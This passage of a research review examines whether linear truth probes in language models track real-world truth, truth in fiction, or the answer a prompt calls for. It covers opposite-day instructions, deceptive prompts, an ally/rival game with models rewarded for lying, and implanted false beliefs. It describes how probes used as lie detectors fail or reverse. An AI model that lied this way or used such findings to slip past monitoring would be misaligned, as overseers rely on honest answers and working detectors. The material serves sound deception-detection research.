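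The two-direction model of negation suggests a possible explanation, although Ying and colleagues don't apply it here. Suppose that one direction, t_W, points from false to true with or without the instruction to be dishonest, while another, t_F, reverses under the instruction. These correspond to t_G and t_P, except that the labels are reversed as well. On a difference-of-means probe trained on plain statements, the gap between honest and dishonest statements is therefore 4(|t_F|² − |t_W|²), which is close to 0 if the two directions have similar lengths. The model is too simple to explain everything, because it gives the same gap when a probe transfers the other way, whereas the actual results, 0.55 one way and 0.28 the other, lie on opposite sides of chance.

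The probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on each. If plain and expectation-inverted examples are equally common, t_W cancels and the combined direction is 2t_F. A single probe can succeed on both the plain and the inverted examples only if it ranks true statements higher in one set and false statements higher in the other. So the direction that Ying and colleagues call domain-general can't represent world truth. It follows whatever each dataset labels as honest, which for sycophancy is the answer the model gave without pressure.

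### Why the weighted cosine predicts transfer

The plain cosine between the probes was near 0 for most pairs of datasets, even when one probe worked almost perfectly on the other's data. It would therefore misleadingly suggest that truth about fiction is unrelated to truth about the world. The covariance-weighted cosine corrects this and predicts almost perfectly how well a probe transfers from one dataset to another. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, it accounted for at least 95 per cent of the variance in transfer, while the plain cosine accounted for between 1 and 55 per cent.

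Ying and colleagues leave the reason for this close relationship to future work, but a short calculation explains much of it. Let δ be the average true activation minus the average false one in the test set, and let Σ be the covariance within each group. If both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, the best linear probe is w_B = Σ⁻¹δ. For a probe w_A from another dataset, it follows that

w_AᵀΣw_B = w_A·δ.

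Dividing the gap w_A·δ by the standard deviation of w_A's scores gives that probe's separation, d_A. With d_B as the separation of the best probe,

d_A = cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) · d_B.

The weighted cosine is therefore the fraction of the best possible separation that the transferred probe achieves. Ying and colleagues use the covariance of the whole test set, which changes the numbers but not the idea. AUROC is Φ(d_A/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the best probe separates the groups by three standard deviations, its AUROC is 0.98. A transferred probe then has an AUROC of 0.96 if its weighted cosine is 0.8, 0.55 if it is 0.06, and 0.28 if it is −0.27. On these assumptions, probes trained on FLEED produce scores almost unrelated to honesty in the expectation-inverted set, while the probe trained on that set has a mild tendency to score ordinary false statements above true ones.

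### Separating general from specific directions

Good transfer between two kinds of truth doesn't rule out directions that serve only one of them. To look for these, Ying and colleagues removed the shared directions from the activations and tested what was left. They trained a probe on all the datasets, scaled its direction v to length 1, and subtracted the part of every activation that lay along it:

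x′ = x − (x·v)v.

They trained a new probe on the altered activations and repeated the process, which produced a series of general directions at right angles to one another. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading. Next they removed directions that worked for smaller groups of datasets. Finally, they trained probes on one dataset at a time. Most of the resulting directions were accurate on their own kind of truth but near chance on the others.

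A second method, LEACE, alters activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from recovering a chosen label. When Ying and colleagues used it to erase the true-false distinction for one kind of truth, probes trained on the other kinds still worked on their own data. So a probe can separate true from false empirical claims without using any information that linearly separates true from false claims about fiction. Erasing one kind of truth also damaged transfer between some of the remaining kinds, but not between others. To account for this pattern, they estimated how much of the truth-related information each combination of datasets shares. They attributed most of it to directions shared by three to six datasets.

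Ordinary and fictional truth therefore overlap only partly. Some of the specific directions may reflect the datasets more than the kinds of truth, because a single model wrote most of the claims. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this could have introduced spurious features.

They also tested whether these directions affect answers. Using the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,024 factual questions, they compared the probability of the correct answer a⁺ with that of a wrong answer of the same type a⁻, such as another person's name. They added a multiple of a direction at layer 15 and measured the change in

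log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻).

The 14 specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5 per cent. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced the ratio by about 7 per cent. Where the model was already most confident of the correct answer, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11. The helpful directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

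These effects are too small to turn many wrong answers into right ones. They may also reflect the choice of test, because factual questions suit directions learned from factual datasets. The general direction also had to fit sycophantic answers, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction might be only a sum of specific ones, which probes can read while the model relies on the specific ones. If so, success in ranking claims about fiction would not show that a model uses the same standard of truth for fiction and fact.

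### The silent "in the story"

David Lewis gave an influential account of such claims in "Truth in Fiction" (1978). On his view, someone who says "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" usually means "In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" but leaves out the prefix. Read without the prefix, the sentence is false or has no truth value, because Holmes never existed. Lewis used the prefix to explain why we can't conclude that Holmes lived in a bank from the premises that he lived at 221B Baker Street and that the building at that address was a bank. Only the first premise has the implied prefix.

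Without the prefix, neither claim about Captain America's real name describes an actual person, so a probe that tracked real-world truth should not score Steve Rogers above Tony Stark. "Peter Pan cannot fly" would arguably be true, because Peter Pan does not exist. Such a probe should have an AUROC of about 0.5 or lower on the fictional set. Transfer to fiction is therefore evidence that the probes track truth within the fictional frame.

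That evidence is weaker than it seems, because the prefixed sentence is true of the actual world. "In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" correctly describes a real book. A model could learn this the way it learns who wrote the book, without representing Middle-earth as a separate world with its own facts. The request "Please tell me a fact" makes this reading more likely. Bao and colleagues distinguish factuality, which depends on world knowledge, from contextual truthfulness, which may rest on fictional information, but familiar claims about famous characters fit both categories.

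These claims also don't conflict with anything else the model has learned, since no real Frodo took the Ring somewhere else. The probes could therefore follow fiction when no real-world fact contradicts it and still follow the real world when the two conflict.

Another explanation is word association. "Captain America" and "Steve Rogers" often occur together, as "Paris" and "France" do, and a model could pair them without judging whether either claim is true. A harder test would use claims that are true in a story but never stated in it, and Lewis held that there are many of these. Roughly, he considered the possible worlds where somebody tells the story as known fact, and counted a claim as true in the story if it holds in the ones that differ least from ours. By this standard, Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo in the stories, because the real Baker Street is nearer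 to Paddington. A model would have to combine the story with the geography of London to work that out, and word associations would help less. FLEED's fictional claims appear to be mostly well-known facts about famous characters, which a model can recall.

Ravfogel and colleagues' account of why truth directions emerge suggests that they should transfer to fiction to some extent. If a page gets Captain America's name right, its other claims about him are more likely to be right too, so a model can use accuracy about a story to predict text just as it uses accuracy about the world. Their supporting data come from news articles in which annotators labelled whether each reported event happened. Among events with a definite label, 2.1 per cent were labelled false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as they would be if false events were distributed at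 random. However, such labels usually record how the text presents an event, so the clustering may partly reflect articles denying that events happened rather than reporting them wrongly. Ravfogel and colleagues give no comparable count for fiction.

### Fiction as neither true nor false

Other researchers train probes not to count story truths as true. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, placed claims about fictional entities in a third category, neither true nor false. They have since revised the paper and retitled it *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. For example, "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is correct for the cartoon where the city appears, but they label it "neither" because they want probes to target real-world truth. The distinction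 matters most for their medical statements, where a fictional drug can cure a fictional disease.

The category comes from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which counts a statement as true for a model if the model has learned enough to support it, false if the model has learned enough to support its negation, and neither otherwise. This definition suits "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", whose place names came from a random name generator. It suits statements about Bikini Bottom less well, because training text offers plenty of support for its location. Dies and colleagues thus group statements that a model cannot judge with statements that it could easily judge by the standard of the story.

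Dies and colleagues measure how far a probe's boundary moves when they change the labels. They first train a baseline probe to separate true statements about the real world from everything else. They then relabel one group of "neither" statements as true and train a new probe on activations from the same layer. Among the held-out real-world truths that the baseline probe accepts, the retraction rate is the fraction that the new probe rejects.

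The original version covered 16 models and reported that relabelling made-up statements moved the boundary most, while familiar fiction moved it less. The revised version covers 21 models with about 3 to 73 billion parameters and reports only small movements. The median retraction rate stayed below 2 per cent for cities, 4 per cent for medical statements and 8 per cent for word definitions. Made-up statements often moved the boundary at least as much as fiction, especially for medicine and definitions, but with effects this small the order was not consistent.

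Prompts had a much larger effect. Dies and colleagues put 100 statements of one type before a true statement and asked whether the true statement was true, false or neither. For cities, the median retraction rate after made-up statements was 51 or 53 per cent, depending on how the names were generated. It was 27 per cent after fictional statements, and 17 per cent when all the fictional statements were true in their stories. For word definitions, the rates were 49 and 67 per cent after made-up statements and 34 and 29 per cent after fictional ones. Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar content destabilises a model's judgments more than familiar fiction does. But a long list of places that don't exist could also make "neither" look like the expected reply, and they count that reply as a retraction.

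Neither experiment shows where fictional truths lie along a truth direction. A low retraction rate means only that the new probe still classifies most real-world truths as true. This could happen because the fictional statements were already close to the true ones, or because they differ along some unrelated direction, which the new probe can use without changing how it classifies statements about real cities. One condition relabels only the claims that are true in their stories, so the probe must separate them from claims that are false there, but the retraction rate still counts only real-world truths.

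Ying and colleagues' results are compatible with these. They compared true claims about fiction with false ones, so an AUROC near 1 depends only on how the probe ranks claims within fiction. If real truths scored 3 on a probe, real falsehoods −3, fictional truths −1 and fictional falsehoods −7, the ranking would be perfect within each group, yet every fictional claim would fall below a cut-off of 0. Fiction would lower the scores by 4 without changing the truth direction, just as a framing can shift a threshold. A probe trained on Dies and colleagues' labels could use such a shift, or create one by combining a truth direction with a direction for fictional subjects.

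The revised paper also reports that, across models and topics, the key words in fictional claims that are true in their stories tended to be more probable than those in fictional claims overall. A probe that relied on familiar word pairings would therefore tend to get claims about fiction right as well.

### The same falsehood with and without a story

To separate these explanations, researchers would need a statement that is false in the real world but true in a story. They could train a probe on plain statements, then use it to compare "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Japan" with no story, inside a story where Paris is in Japan, and in a sentence about the real world after the story ends. The table shows which statement should score higher in each case.

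| What the probe follows | No story | Inside the story | About the real world, after the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| World truth | France | France | France |
| Truth in the frame | France | Japan | France |
| Words paired in the recent text | France | Japan | Japan |

On Lewis's account, stories inherit most facts from the real world, so a novel that moves Paris normally leaves Rome in Italy. Statements about Rome can therefore serve as a control. If the probe tracks truth in the story, its ranking should reverse for Paris and stay the same for Rome. If it reverses for both, the story has changed something broader than the location of Paris.

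No published study seems to have run this comparison with a linear truth probe. Lampinen and colleagues came close by placing science-fiction stories in the context, and the stories had only a weak effect on the study's factuality scores. Two other studies put real-world falsehoods in the prompt but present them as facts.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct accept false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. In one condition, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (text placed before a conversation to instruct the model), and the researchers kept the most effective. They trained a logistic probe at layer 35 on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to statements about the implanted claims. For most claims, the prompt alone made the probe classify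 the false statement as true and the real fact as false.

However, the probe generally did not reverse on the most blatant falsehoods, such as "Gravity follows an inverse cube law". The claim that Paris is in Japan would probably fall in the same category. A story may also have less influence than a prompt written to persuade, since it gives the model no reason to revise what it has learned about the world.

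Even where the probe reversed, the model seems to have retained the original fact. When Slocum and colleagues told it to answer from common sense and first principles, or had a second model argue against the false claim, it often stopped affirming the claim. It was much less likely to stop affirming claims implanted by synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many invented documents that treat a claim as true. The researchers also trained a more demanding set of probes on Llama 3.1 8B to detect implanted falsehoods, and these still detected most of them. The exceptions were plausible claims about recent events that finetuning had implanted.

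Slocum and colleagues found a possible link to fiction in one of these more demanding probes. Some of its components responded to hypothetical scenarios and lowered its truth score, which suggests that the model may represent implanted claims somewhat like hypotheticals. They also found components that responded to how normal a text seems, and they note that the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. The probe may have relied on that difference instead.

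Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a different result in Qwen3-8B. They put a single false sentence in a tag marked "facts" and measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up in the model's middle layers. To do this they used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates an activation into the words it makes more likely in the output. In the original model, these words came up much more strongly than when the prompt contained no fact. After they trained the model on documents about many other tagged facts, a new false fact produced roughly the same reading as a true one.

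The original model sometimes went along with a tagged falsehood, but it almost always named the prompt as the source. The trained model sometimes cited the prompt too, with phrases like "the provided facts state that". Naming the source is close to stating Lewis's prefix explicitly, but here too the falsehoods were presented as assertions, not as part of a story. The lens readings are also harder to interpret because the original model was reading responses written by the trained model. Unexpected text alone might have made words for error appear in the readings, although the researchers found similar results when they examined only the prompt.

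The same paper tested whether models can tell real things from fictional ones. It compared the probabilities of the two possible continuations of prompts such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is", using 24 real and 24 fictional names in each comparison. The original Qwen model separated the two groups well. A model can therefore identify Hogwarts as fictional and perhaps still rank true claims about it above false ones along a truth direction. Pairs such as "Frodo is a fictional character" and "Frodo is a real person" would test this more directly, because the true statement is false within the story.

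We can't yet tell whether the disagreement between the two studies comes from the models, the prompts or the measurements. Slocum and colleagues used a larger model, a much more elaborate prompt and a probe that compares two rival statements. Sutradhar and Roger used a one-sentence prompt and counted words that mean error, which might appear even when a truth probe favours the false statement. A future study could apply both measurements to one model, placing the same falsehood in a "facts" tag, a persuasive prompt and a novel.

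## Instructions to answer falsely or in reverse

An instruction to lie or to answer in reverse changes the answer that the prompt calls for, but not the facts. Under such an instruction, probes trained on ordinary prompts often track that answer instead of the truth.

### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues assembled yes-or-no questions about basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", half with the correct answer "yes" and half "no". They gave Gemma 3 27B each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation while the model processed that one-word answer. Because they supplied the answers, they could compare the right and wrong answers to every question, including answers the model would not have given. They trained a logistic probe on 90 per cent of the questions, with no earlier conversation in the prompt, to pick out factual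 answers, and tested it on the rest.

They summarised the results with their margin score:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)].

Here φ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the non-factual answer. If a prompt raises the scores of both answers to a question by the same amount, the change cancels, so a shifted threshold can't make the margin negative. A general preference for "Yes" also cancels, because the questions are balanced. But the margin is a total, so it can be negative even if the factual answer still scores higher on some questions.

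With no earlier conversation, the probe separated the held-out answers cleanly. The researchers then added a short scripted exchange before each question, in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees in reverse, by replying that today is not opposite day. Two examples follow, including one in which the model confirms that the Earth is larger than the sun. The announcement alone shrank the margin substantially, and the examples made it negative. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Both probes also reversed in Qwen3 14B, though with more noise, probably because that model got fewer of the questions right to begin with.

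Gemma's own answers also reversed. Its accuracy fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent on the factual questions and from 90.0 to 26.7 per cent on questions about what kind of system it is. Lampinen and colleagues' explanation is that post-training encourages factual answers, so on ordinary prompts a probe for "the right thing to say here" is indistinguishable from a probe for facts.

Lampinen and colleagues corrected this by adding opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set, still labelled by the facts. A direction that follows what the prompt calls for gets these new examples wrong, so the training favours a direction that ranks factual answers higher under both prompts. They used this new direction for the rest of their experiments. They also chose the layer partly by how well the probe did on held-out opposite-day questions, which partly explains its success on them. The correction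 covers only the kind of reversal in the training set, and the new direction still reversed on some questions after role-played conversations.

### What stays decodable under a deceptive instruction

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under three prompts. One describes an honest assistant, one is neutral, and one describes a dishonest assistant who must "assess the following statement incorrectly". The statements include affirmative and negated statements on the six topics that Bürger and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

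| Model | Affirmative, neutral prompt | Affirmative, deceptive prompt | Negated, neutral prompt | Negated, deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 10 | 94 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 16 | 96 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98 | 60 | 98 | 69 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96 | 49 | 91 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97 | 79 | 94 | 86 |
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 92 | 91 | 61 |

The paper describes all its models as readily following the deceptive instruction, but only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B reversed most of their answers to affirmative statements. Gemma-2-2B scored close to 50 per cent on almost every dataset, which is what a model would score by giving the same answer to every statement. The internal analysis covers only the two models that mostly obeyed.

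Long and colleagues trained separate probes for each prompt and layer to predict the answer that the prompt called for, using the activation at the last token before the answer. With a probe based on the general truth direction t_G, average accuracy under the deceptive prompt stayed near chance in the first eight layers of Llama, then rose to about 80 per cent by layer 15. In Gemma it reached 84 per cent at layer 21. The truthful and neutral prompts gave similar curves. Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the factual information and that later layers change which word it outputs, although they note that probes can't prove this.

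The first half of that inference is sound. The deceptive prompt prescribes "False" for every true statement and "True" for every false one, so a probe for the prescribed answer is a truth probe with its sign reversed. Its accuracy shows that the activations still distinguish true statements from false ones. But each prompt had its own probe, so this doesn't show that the same direction distinguishes them under all three prompts. Even a single direction that predicted the prescribed answer under all three would be tracking the answer rather than truth, because a truth direction would predict the opposite of the prescribed answer under the deceptive prompt. The informative test would be to train a probe under the truthful prompt and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one.

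Long and colleagues also looked for changes with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. They averaged each feature's strength over a dataset under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts, then compared the averages. In Llama, the deceptive and truthful averages moved apart between layers 10 and 16 and were farthest apart at layer 16. In Gemma, they were farthest apart at layer 21. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The pattern also held for more varied claims, even though true and false claims did not separate in a plot of the two main components of their activations.

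Long and colleagues interpret this as a reorientation of the truth axis, but averaging over a whole dataset hides that axis. If about half of the statements are true, the differences between true and false statements mostly cancel, leaving the effect of the prompt itself. The deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", so we would expect some change in the average whether or not the truth direction moves. The same problem affects the individual features, which Long and colleagues selected because their average strength differed most between prompts. One at layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful prompt, and one at layer 32 mainly under the deceptive prompt. Both could be responding to which instruction is present. A truth feature that flipped would respond to true statements under one instruction and to false statements under the other.

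In a follow-up, *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that matter to a probe also matter to the model's answer. They applied Bürger and colleagues' probe to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B under the same deceptive instruction. They then ranked 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly a small change in each would move the model between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

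They then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. None of these removals made the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy did not rise above its starting level of 40 per cent.

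Tiwari and colleagues explain the one-sided result by proposing that the shared features carry evidence of truth, so removing them makes the model less likely to answer "True". But a model that follows the instruction should answer "False" when it has evidence that a statement is true, so removing that evidence should make "True" more likely. The result makes more sense if these features support the answer "True" itself, whether or not the statement is true, which would be unsurprising one token before the model answers.

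### Why ordinary prompts can't identify a truth probe

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, argues that the ambiguity starts with the labels. In any prompt where the model should answer truthfully, the true answer is also the prescribed answer, so labeling the training examples by either property produces identical labels and the same probe. Jayabahu calls this agreement between the labels perfect aliasing. Accuracy on more examples of the same kind cannot show which property the probe tracks, because the labels match there too.

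To separate the properties, Jayabahu built a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt also assigns a letter to each value, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the assignment changes from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to produce.

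Now take a probe fitted only on ally trials and apply it to rival trials. There the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth).

The equation holds for any scores because reversing every label reverses every comparison, as with negated sentences and the clauses inside them. So "this truth probe fell to 0.01" and "this prescribed-answer probe reached 0.99" describe the same result.

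An invented example shows what the ordinary prompts hide. Suppose that each activation is

a = μ + w·t_W + c·t_C,

where w is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and c is +1 if the prescribed answer is "true" and −1 if it is "false". The vectors t_W and t_C are the directions for world truth and for the prescribed answer. On ordinary prompts c equals w, so the activation is μ + w(t_W + t_C), and the data reveal only the sum of the two vectors. Under an instruction to reverse, c equals −w, and the activation becomes μ + w(t_W − t_C).

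We assume the two vectors are at right angles. We subtract μ from each activation and score the result along t_W + t_C, the direction that a difference-of-means probe would find on ordinary prompts.

| Length of t_W | Length of t_C | True statement, ordinary prompt | False statement, ordinary prompt | True statement, reversed | False statement, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 10 | −10 | 8 | −8 |
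| 1 | 3 | 10 | −10 | −8 | 8 |

The two rows are identical on ordinary prompts and opposite under reversal, so reversed prompts show which vector is longer. The same algebra applies to negated statements and to the expectation-inverted lies that Ying and colleagues tested.

The same picture explains why Lampinen and colleagues' repair works. If half of the training examples come from reversed prompts and the labels follow the facts, t_C cancels and the difference of means is 2t_W. If the labels follow the prescribed answers instead, t_W cancels. This picture is greatly simplified, since a real instruction could lengthen, shorten or turn either vector, and a logistic probe doesn't necessarily weight the two by their lengths.

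### Results from the ally and rival game

Jayabahu trained some models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, and instructed others to lie to rivals. For each model, Jayabahu trained two logistic probes to predict the true bit, one on ally trials alone and the other on ally and rival trials together. The probes used final-layer activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives each probe's AUROC for the true bit on held-out rival trials.

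| Model | How it learned to answer rivals | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, average of three runs | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
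| Llama-3.1-8B, different training settings | Rewards | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first five rows, the probe fitted on ally trials reversed almost completely, while the other probe ranked the same rival trials perfectly. The reversal happened late in the network. In one Gemma run, the ally-fitted probe was accurate in the middle layers, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and stayed at 0 from layer 29 through the last layer, 42. In the illustration's terms, t_W would be longer in the middle layers and t_C longer near the output.

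The last two rows show that the identity doesn't force a reversal. It fixes the relation between the two AUROCs but not which of them is high. The models in these rows failed to learn the game. They told allies the truth but gave every rival the same value, which was false about half the time. The prescribed answer for rivals was still the opposite of the bit, but the ally-fitted probe kept ranking the bit correctly.

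One explanation is that the ally-fitted probe follows the answer the model is about to give, not the one the task prescribes. If that answer is the same for every rival, it adds a constant to the scores, and the ranking depends on any remaining trace of the true bit. This explanation fits the instructed Gemma model less well, because that model told rivals the truth on about a fifth of trials. A score that only matched its answers would have an AUROC of about 0.2 for truth, not 0.015, though a graded leaning towards one answer could still produce the lower figure. Comparing the scores with the model's actual answers on the trials where it disobeyed would help to test the explanation, but Jayabahu doesn't report that comparison.

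Besides separating the labels, fitting on both kinds of trial increased the training set from about 350 examples to about 700 and added rival trials with the true bit marked. Jayabahu therefore claims only that the bit remains linearly recoverable, not that separating the labels accounts for the whole improvement. The method is also limited in practice, because someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying has no labelled lies to train on.

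A further experiment shows that the ordinary prompts constrain a probe very little. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to mislead rivals, gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, and fitted a new probe on the ally trials for each. Across 14 of the versions, these probes' AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted under the remaining version and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14, which suggests that the low scores came from refitting the probe rather than from wordings that reversed the truth direction. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both classified held-out ally trials perfectly.

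In the illustration, many mixtures of t_W and t_C separate ordinary prompts perfectly, and a small change in the training data can move a logistic probe from one mixture to another. So a difference between probes trained separately on each prompt, as in Long and colleagues' work, does not necessarily mean that the model's representation has changed. Results from a frozen probe can also be misleading. The score of a direction learned from both kinds of trial fell to 0.282 when Jayabahu tested it on a version of the game in which the model had to work out the bit, even though new probes could recover the bit there.

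von Klinski and colleagues found the same kind of confusion outside the game, in Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models. In one of their tests, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and breaks the instruction, while a wrong answer comes in square brackets and obeys it. In another, the prompt states a scoring rule that rewards false answers and gives examples that follow it, which makes the false answer to the next question more likely than the true one. A third test sets truth against a character's private belief. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three.

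Their own probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three tests. Its success with the brackets is less surprising than its success on the other two, because the training data already separated truth from obedience. Like Lampinen and colleagues' repair, it works by including examples that separate truth from a competing property, so someone has to think of that property first.

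### What a reversal implies about lost knowledge

When a truth probe scores close to zero AUROC on a lying model, this suggests that the model still represents something related to truth and has not hidden it. An AUROC of 0.006 separates true from false statements exactly as well as one of 0.994, but with the order reversed. If the activations held nothing related to truth, the probe would score around 0.5.

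The answers support the same conclusion. On balanced yes-or-no questions, a model with no access to the facts would be right half the time. Gemma was right only 11.8 per cent of the time on opposite day, so it must have used the facts to give wrong answers. This argument doesn't extend to Gemma-2-2B's scores near 50 per cent under the deceptive prompt, which a model could produce with or without the facts. Jayabahu recommends reporting the rate of false answers separately for each true value, which would reveal a model that gives the same reply every time.

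But a model could use the facts early, compute a false answer, and keep only that answer in its last layers. In these trials, the true bit matches the prescribed answer when the user is an ally and is the opposite when the user is a rival, so it is the exclusive-or of the answer and the user's role. A linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or from those two features alone. The probes fitted on both kinds of trial still recovered the true bit perfectly at the final layer, so the activation there contains more than those two features.

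The probe could be reading a leftover copy of the prompt, which states the bit outright. To test this, Jayabahu replaced the stated bit with a comparison, such as whether one queue holds fewer items than another. The rule sometimes asked for "fewer" and sometimes for "more", so neither the numbers nor the rule's wording revealed the answer on its own. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit had been readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computed the result. However, this model lied much less consistently, misleading rivals on 54.5 per cent of trials and answering allies correctly on 73.3 per cent. Three attempts to train a consistent liar on this task with rewards failed.

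Jayabahu also followed Llama-3.1-8B through three training runs that rewarded it for lying to rivals. The ally-fitted probe at the final layer kept an AUROC of 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals on more than 90 per cent of trials. Within a few checkpoints, as the lying became almost universal, its AUROC fell to near 0, which means its readings had reversed. The bit stayed recoverable in the middle layers, where the AUROC was at least 0.86 at every checkpoint.

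Wrong answers also don't reliably show that a model lacks the knowledge. In two tests with the comparison task, an instructed Llama-3.1-8B told allies the truth about half the time, no better than guessing. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial still recovered the correct bit, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.96.

None of these results shows that a lying model uses information about the truth in its last layers. Jayabahu added each probe's direction to the activations on rival trials to test whether the answers changed. In the Gemma model trained by rewards, the direction fitted on both kinds of trial produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. A much larger push did change answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In the instructed Gemma model, on trials where the true bit was 1, pushing along that direction varied the share of truthful answers between 37 and 52 per cent. The ally-fitted direction varied it between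 16 and 93 per cent, although it ranked the truth in reverse at that layer. Each push was the same on every trial, so it may have favoured one answer regardless of the bit. Still, the direction that tracked the truth more accurately had less effect on the model's answers.

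## Role-played conversations and historical personas

Unlike an instruction to answer in reverse, a role brings its own set of beliefs. A model playing a mystic has to answer as someone who believes that chakras carry spiritual power, and a model playing a Victorian naturalist has to answer as someone who knows nothing of DNA. Two studies from 2026 tested whether truth scores follow the beliefs of the role, and their results seem to conflict. Lampinen and colleagues found that scores reversed on the topic of a role-played conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues had models play historical figures and found that, under most kinds of role-play, scores for the figures' false beliefs hardly moved towards true.

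### Reversals confined to the topic of a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues reused the probe they had trained to withstand opposite day, and placed one of two conversations before each test question. In one, which Shanahan and Singler published in 2024, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma 3 27B had written neither conversation, but the researchers put its name into the scripts and replayed them as though it had produced the model's side.

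After each turn, they tested general questions about basic science and what kind of system the model is, as well as questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" As in the opposite-day experiment, they measured the margin between factual and non-factual answers.

The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions on the topic it turned negative in both conversations, so the probe scored the non-factual answers higher overall. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar pattern:

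| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

For the consciousness questions, the researchers count the model's denial that it has experiences as factual, but that label is disputed. They added the chakras conversation because its questions have clearer answers, and in that conversation Gemma's replies reversed completely.

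The effect did not depend on the choice of layer. From around layer 24 to 26, where the probe first separated general facts reliably, the topic questions scored lower than the general ones at every layer. The scores also changed in much the same way when the researchers gave Gemma the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies instead of using a script written by someone else. CCS, which needs no truth labels, did worse. Many of the CCS runs that classified at least 90 per cent of general questions correctly without a conversation fell below chance on general questions after one.

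The smaller 12-billion-parameter Gemma also reversed on the topic questions, though somewhat more weakly, while the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change. Lampinen and colleagues note that the smallest model may be worse at using a long context. They could not repeat the experiment on Qwen3 14B because it answered only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, which left no clear ranking to reverse. The evidence on long conversations therefore comes from one model family and a handful of scripts.

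### Debates, corrections and stories

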